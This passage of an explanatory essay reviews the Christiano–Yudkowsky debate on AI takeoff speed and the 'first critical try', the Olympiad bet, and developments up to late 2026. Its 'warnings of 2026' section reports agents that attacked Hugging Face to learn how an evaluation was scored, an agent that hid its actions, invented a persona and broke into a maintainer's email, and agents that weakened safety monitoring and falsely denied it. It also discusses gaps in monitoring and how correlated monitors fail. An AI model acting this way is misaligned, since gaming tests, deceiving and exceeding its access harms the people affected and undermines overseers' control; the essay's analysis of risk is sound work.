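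Christiano also predicted that alignment would get 5–50% of total investment, depending on how bad the risks looked. Alfour expected 1–5%, and doubted that funders could tell good work from bad. He didn't think laboratory demonstrations would persuade people, and expected a real AI to avoid misbehaving until it was strong enough to win. Christiano thought the leading companies would find the right demonstration compelling, because their main reason for not slowing down was that existing systems posed very little risk.

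### The gap between before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the first critical try in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They wrote that the central difficulty in aligning superintelligence is "navigating the gap between before and after", where "before" is when developers can observe their failures and learn from them, and "after" is when a failure kills them.

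In *More Was Possible* (2025), a review for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier argued that the claim that developers get only one try depends on a fast takeoff. She thinks they will get more than one if progress is continuous, even if it is quick. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't need a fast takeoff, but she wasn't convinced. *Contra Collier on IABIED* sides with Yudkowsky, arguing that developers may learn something from an AI that tries to take over and fails, but they don't gain experience with an AI that could have succeeded. This is right about the number of tries, but it doesn't show that the first try with an AI that could succeed will probably fail.

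Yudkowsky had tried to show this a month before the book came out, in the comments on MIRI's *The Problem*, an introduction to the risk of extinction from AI. He imagined a city raising a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city down. Whether the dragon grows up in a day or a decade, the city has to rely on what it learned while the dragon was too small to be dangerous.

Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, agreed that this involves some risk but asked why the lessons would probably fail, noting that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. He argued that AIs may start wanting to take over much earlier or much later than they become able to. In the first case, developers can study the problem in weak systems, and in the second, they will first have the help of very capable AIs that aren't working against them. The philosopher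 William MacAskill, quoted in *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, similarly thinks the book skips the crucial period when humans and slightly weaker AIs could work together on aligning the next generation.

Yudkowsky replied with a hypothetical example, using rough numbers, in which two dozen things change when AIs become able to take over. Developers have already seen signs of twelve and correctly imagine six more, but the other six surprise them. If those surprises cause a third of the developers' solutions to fail, everyone dies.

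*generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a fictional dialogue about this argument, questions whether the changes are separate risks. If 24 independent things each have a 95% chance of going well, the chance that they all do is 0.95^24, or about 29%. But someone could make almost any success look unlikely by dividing it into enough parts. An image generator has to get hands, birds and colors right, and it does because what it learns about one helps with the others.

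The risk also depends on whether developers need every solution to work. One commenter on the dragon argument suggested using several monitors, any of which could reveal a dangerous AI. If each of three monitors has an independent one-in-three chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 1 in 27. But if the same unexpected problem would make all of them fail, the chance is still one in three. A commenter on the dialogue thought the developers' record would be informative. A team that fixes one problem after another has shown that it can fix problems, but also that it doesn't anticipate them.

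Barak expects a long series of models rather than a single gap. Each model will be a little more capable than the last and trusted with a little more, so developers will always be applying what they learned from earlier models to the next one. He doesn't believe an alignment method could work one day and fail completely after 16 more hours of training, which he thinks the book's scenario requires. He expects to see failures grow over time, though he admits people might explain them away. If AI does end in catastrophe, he thinks it will be because people had many chances to prevent it and missed them all.

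## What the exchanges settled and what has happened since

In the 2021 talks, Christiano pressed for predictions that would show who was right before AI became dangerous. He expected coding assistants to improve steadily and thought investment in AI might reach trillions of dollars. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everyone suddenly died. These forecasts differ mostly about the end, so better coding assistants and ordinary growth before then would fit both.

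Christiano and Yudkowsky did look for earlier differences between their predictions. In the comments on Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Yudkowsky listed things he thought were more likely if Christiano was right than if he was: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ended, or someone spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano didn't expect many ordinary programmers to earn that much, and he thought people would have to face the danger from misaligned AI before anyone spent $10 trillion on one model. He was happy to bet on growth, but the payout would be unsatisfying because Yudkowsky could hardly win before 2045 unless the world was about to end.

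They also looked for something Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he too could be badly wrong, but found nothing that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky said he had trouble finding events that he thought were more than 75% likely and that weren't obvious to everyone. That is consistent with thinking the future is hard to predict, but it meant that Christiano made most of the forecasts that events could refute.

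### The Olympiad wager

The one bet Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed on was about whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six hard problems. The forecasting site Metaculus put the chance at about 8%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and settled on 8%.

The terms required an AI built before the contest to win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, under the time limits and other conditions of an existing competition called the IMO Grand Challenge. Christiano separately gave a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, usually the sixth. The two staked their credibility rather than money. A gold would count as one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favor, because he gave it a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%. If no AI won gold, Christiano would gain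 about an eighth of a bit, because he gave that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%, a ratio of about 1.1.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google reached the gold-medal standard at the International Math Olympiad, each solving five of the six problems and missing the last. People then argued about the terms, because the Grand Challenge required developers to release the AI publicly before the contest, whereas Yudkowsky had spoken of the capability existing by the end of 2025. On the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano explained that "the end of 2025" came from early in the conversation, before he had looked at the problems, and that his 8% applied to the Grand Challenge definition. He eventually confirmed that the market should resolve to yes, so Yudkowsky won.

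Christiano had written beforehand that if he lost, he might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. He reasoned that an early gold would suggest that engineering effort limits progress more than the slow growth of computing power does. He would change his mind somewhat less if the AI couldn't solve the hardest problems.

He also wrote that the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields. Few people had invested in automated theorem proving, and there was almost no trend to extrapolate. The result also depended partly on luck in which problems were set. A commenter who had served on the jury of a harder contest pointed out that the five easiest problems of 2015 would have suited specialized software that had no hope of solving the sixth. Yudkowsky had also thought gold unlikely, so the result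 shows that both men underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics, Christiano more than Yudkowsky.

### Spending, growth and benchmarks

By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some unrelated items, but Christiano's guess about trillions looks good. The spending is limited evidence against Yudkowsky, because he had allowed that AGI might come from a well-funded approach, and the sum he associated with Christiano's world, $10 trillion for one model, is about three times the five companies' total commitments.

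So far the spending has had little effect on economic growth. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. He called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Yudkowsky expected the economy to look like this right up to the end. But Christiano hadn't forecast extraordinary growth by 2026 either. In 2022 he put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at only one in four.

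OpenAI's figures on its own research are more informative because they bear on recursive self-improvement. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), the company estimated that its agents completed 46% of their assigned research tasks without help in October, compared with 23% in March, counting only tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models.

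This fits Christiano's description of a mediocre stage of self-improvement, and OpenAI's agents have been in it for at least seven months. That is evidence against the shortest versions of Yudkowsky's scenario, in which the stage lasts a month or less, but not against a sudden acceleration later. The figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to give the agents, so a doubled success rate doesn't mean that research as a whole goes twice as fast.

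Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, look much more like a jump. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, humans could solve all its environments and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup. Yudkowsky could fairly read this as a system crossing a threshold, but steady improvement can also produce a steep rise on a test of fixed difficulty, because a model scores almost nothing until it can solve the easier environments. Anthropic reached this range at about the same time. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported a score of 79% for its Claude Fable 5.2. Christiano expects close competitors to arrive together in a crowded field, which one wouldn't expect if a single group had found a secret.

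Hardly anyone predicted the pace of recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated AI most. AI experts also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic. Fast progress is compatible with both Christiano's and Yudkowsky's views, since they disagreed about whether progress would be gradual or abrupt.

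### Christiano's changing probabilities

In the discussion that followed the 2021 debate, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff, as defined by his growth test, at about 30%, and the chance of the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky imagined at 10–20%. His estimate for a fast takeoff has risen since. In spring 2026, a commenter reported second-hand that Christiano put the chance of a slow takeoff at 40%. If that figure is right, he now thinks a fast takeoff is more likely than a slow one.

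Christiano never equated gradual progress with safety. In 2023 he told the Bankless podcast that the chance of doom soon after human-level AI might be close to 50-50, Fortune (2023) reported.

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Two months later he told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Field's *'Sock puppets'* (2026) in Forbes Australia. Wells's *Driverless* (2026) reports that he called a takeover in that period "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

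The coin-flip estimate assumes that nobody slows down, so it isn't comparable with the 15%. The one-year figures are more comparable. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano said the risk over the next year looked more like 10% than 1%. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reported that his reasons included the hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month.

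Christiano's warnings differ from his earlier views mainly in timing. His statement describes the same recursive self-improvement he discussed in 2021, though Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) makes it sound like a change of mind by describing him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff. He thinks full automation of AI research could be several months or several years away, and that the six months after it could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the invention of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarked that, except for the timing, Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016.

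But timing matters for the growth test. Christiano told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down, and very little chance that the transition would look smooth. Suppose the world economy first doubles in a single year starting in January 2029, which is late for that scenario. For the takeoff to count as slow, output would have to double over an earlier four-year period, the latest being 2025 to 2028. With growth of about 3% a year in 2025 and 2026, output would then have to grow by about 37% in both 2027 and 2028. If superintelligence comes as soon as Christiano fears and transforms the economy quickly, the takeoff will almost certainly be fast by his definition.

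### Whose forecasts did better?

*reevaluating agi ruin in 2026*, by the pseudonymous writer lc, reviews Yudkowsky's list point by point. The reviewer still agreed with most of the list, but concluded that the past four years of progress had fit Christiano's views better than Yudkowsky's. In 2022 Christiano correctly predicted that developers would train AI on large numbers of short tasks, and that the first big gains in science and engineering would come from AI working closely with people. Yudkowsky's usual defense is that one can know where a rocket will land without knowing its path. The reviewer answered that some of his opponents had predicted the path of AI rather well, and so might understand AI better than he does.

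The commenter who relayed Christiano's 40% objected that nobody had predicted the path precisely, and that although Christiano was ahead, he had lost the Olympiad bet and had since moved toward a fast takeoff. Another commenter, who had agreed with Christiano's arguments before the events, recalled thinking around 2018 that it was completely implausible for an AI to improve itself to superintelligence within days or months, before anything comparable existed. This commenter wrote that people now described the scenario as only a possibility MIRI hadn't ruled out, but that trusting MIRI's writing would still have led to bad predictions.

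A third commenter pointed out that Yudkowsky's 2008 paper on AI risk left the speed of takeoff open and stressed preparing for the fastest plausible case. That fairly describes his position, but it also implies that he said little about the intervening years that anyone could check. He did make some checkable forecasts. In 2022 he bet that by the end of 2026 researchers would not find, inside a language model, any useful pattern whose meaning would have been new to AI and cognitive science in 2006.

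The argument in the comments most relevant to the sharp left turn was about generalization. *AGI Ruin* held that the methods an AI learns for problems we want solved will readily carry over to problems we don't want solved. The reviewer thought this had proved wrong in practice, since companies spend billions of dollars training particular skills, and those skills improve much faster than the rest. A critic replied that training on one narrow skill soon stops working, so companies need a wide variety of tasks, and that each new generation of models improves at nearly everything. Another commenter sided more with the reviewer, because they had thought the training behind OpenAI's early reasoning models might generalize more than it did.

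If the reviewer is right, developers have been getting most of their recent gains by training directly for them. Continued training has the best chance of also keeping an AI's goals in line when its abilities come from this kind of training. Soares's argument is about a later AI that learns mainly in other ways, so evidence from models trained like those of early 2026 can't refute it.

### The warnings of 2026

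Christiano's case for gradual progress implies that weaker systems will misbehave in ways people can see and learn from. By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. In July, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used an unsanctioned message board and about 700 joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

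Christiano gave his Toronto audience another example. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. Field reported that when the project's maintainers got in its way, the agent hid what it had done, created a second persona to argue that its request was reasonable, and broke into a maintainer's email.

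People learned some lessons from this. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for holes in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents, and found at the start that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by earning rewards. OpenAI wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors all such runs for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also agreed to let assessors from four outside organizations work inside the company. California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and members of Congress made three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, though none had become law by early December.

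This is roughly what Christiano predicted, and it would be surprising if AIs always hid their misbehavior until they could win. But Yudkowsky hadn't said they would. In his 2021 commentary, he imagined a weak AI that tries to avoid detection, and operators who notice, back off and try to align it. He expected the operators to fail, and someone else to go ahead anyway.

So the incidents support Christiano's case only if developers fix the causes, and there is little evidence of that. On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied it. The company had no satisfying explanation. In his September statement, Christiano traced the danger to training agents to get as much reward as they can, which developers still do. He told Patel that the companies' risk assessment and governance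 were probably not mature enough for them to notice when things start to go wrong and respond properly.

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report, also published on 20 October, examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. It wasn't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Soares had warned about this kind of evidence in his story of OpenMind. If METR is right, even gradual improvement will remove the main reason for thinking Anthropic's models safe, and nobody has yet shown that alignment can replace it. Christiano can reply that METR noticed this and said so publicly while there was still time to act.

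### What the three still dispute

Christiano, Yudkowsky and Soares all expect developers to lose control of a superintelligence built with anything like present methods, and all want governments to coordinate to prevent it. MIRI calls for an indefinite international halt. Constantin reported that Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft, which he thinks would take at least months and possibly a year. Otherwise, he argues, if a company slowed down for safety, a rival could steal its methods and race ahead.

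Christiano still disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about what people can achieve before the first critical try. He thinks that correcting the ways AIs cheat on their tasks, and building better systems for grading them, will help for the next few generations of models. He doesn't give any single current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, according to Patel, and he hopes that AIs will solve the problem during the intelligence explosion itself. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs capable of solving it would be safe to rely on, or that lessons from weaker systems would apply to stronger ones.

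One reader of the 2021 debate wondered why it mattered, since Yudkowsky and Christiano were both already so worried about alignment. Another answered that people would have to foresee the problems if Yudkowsky was right, but could count on a long period of trial and error if Christiano was. Under Christiano's 2026 forecast, that period could include six months in which AI research advances further than it did in the previous nine years, and people would have to find and correct their mistakes at that pace.
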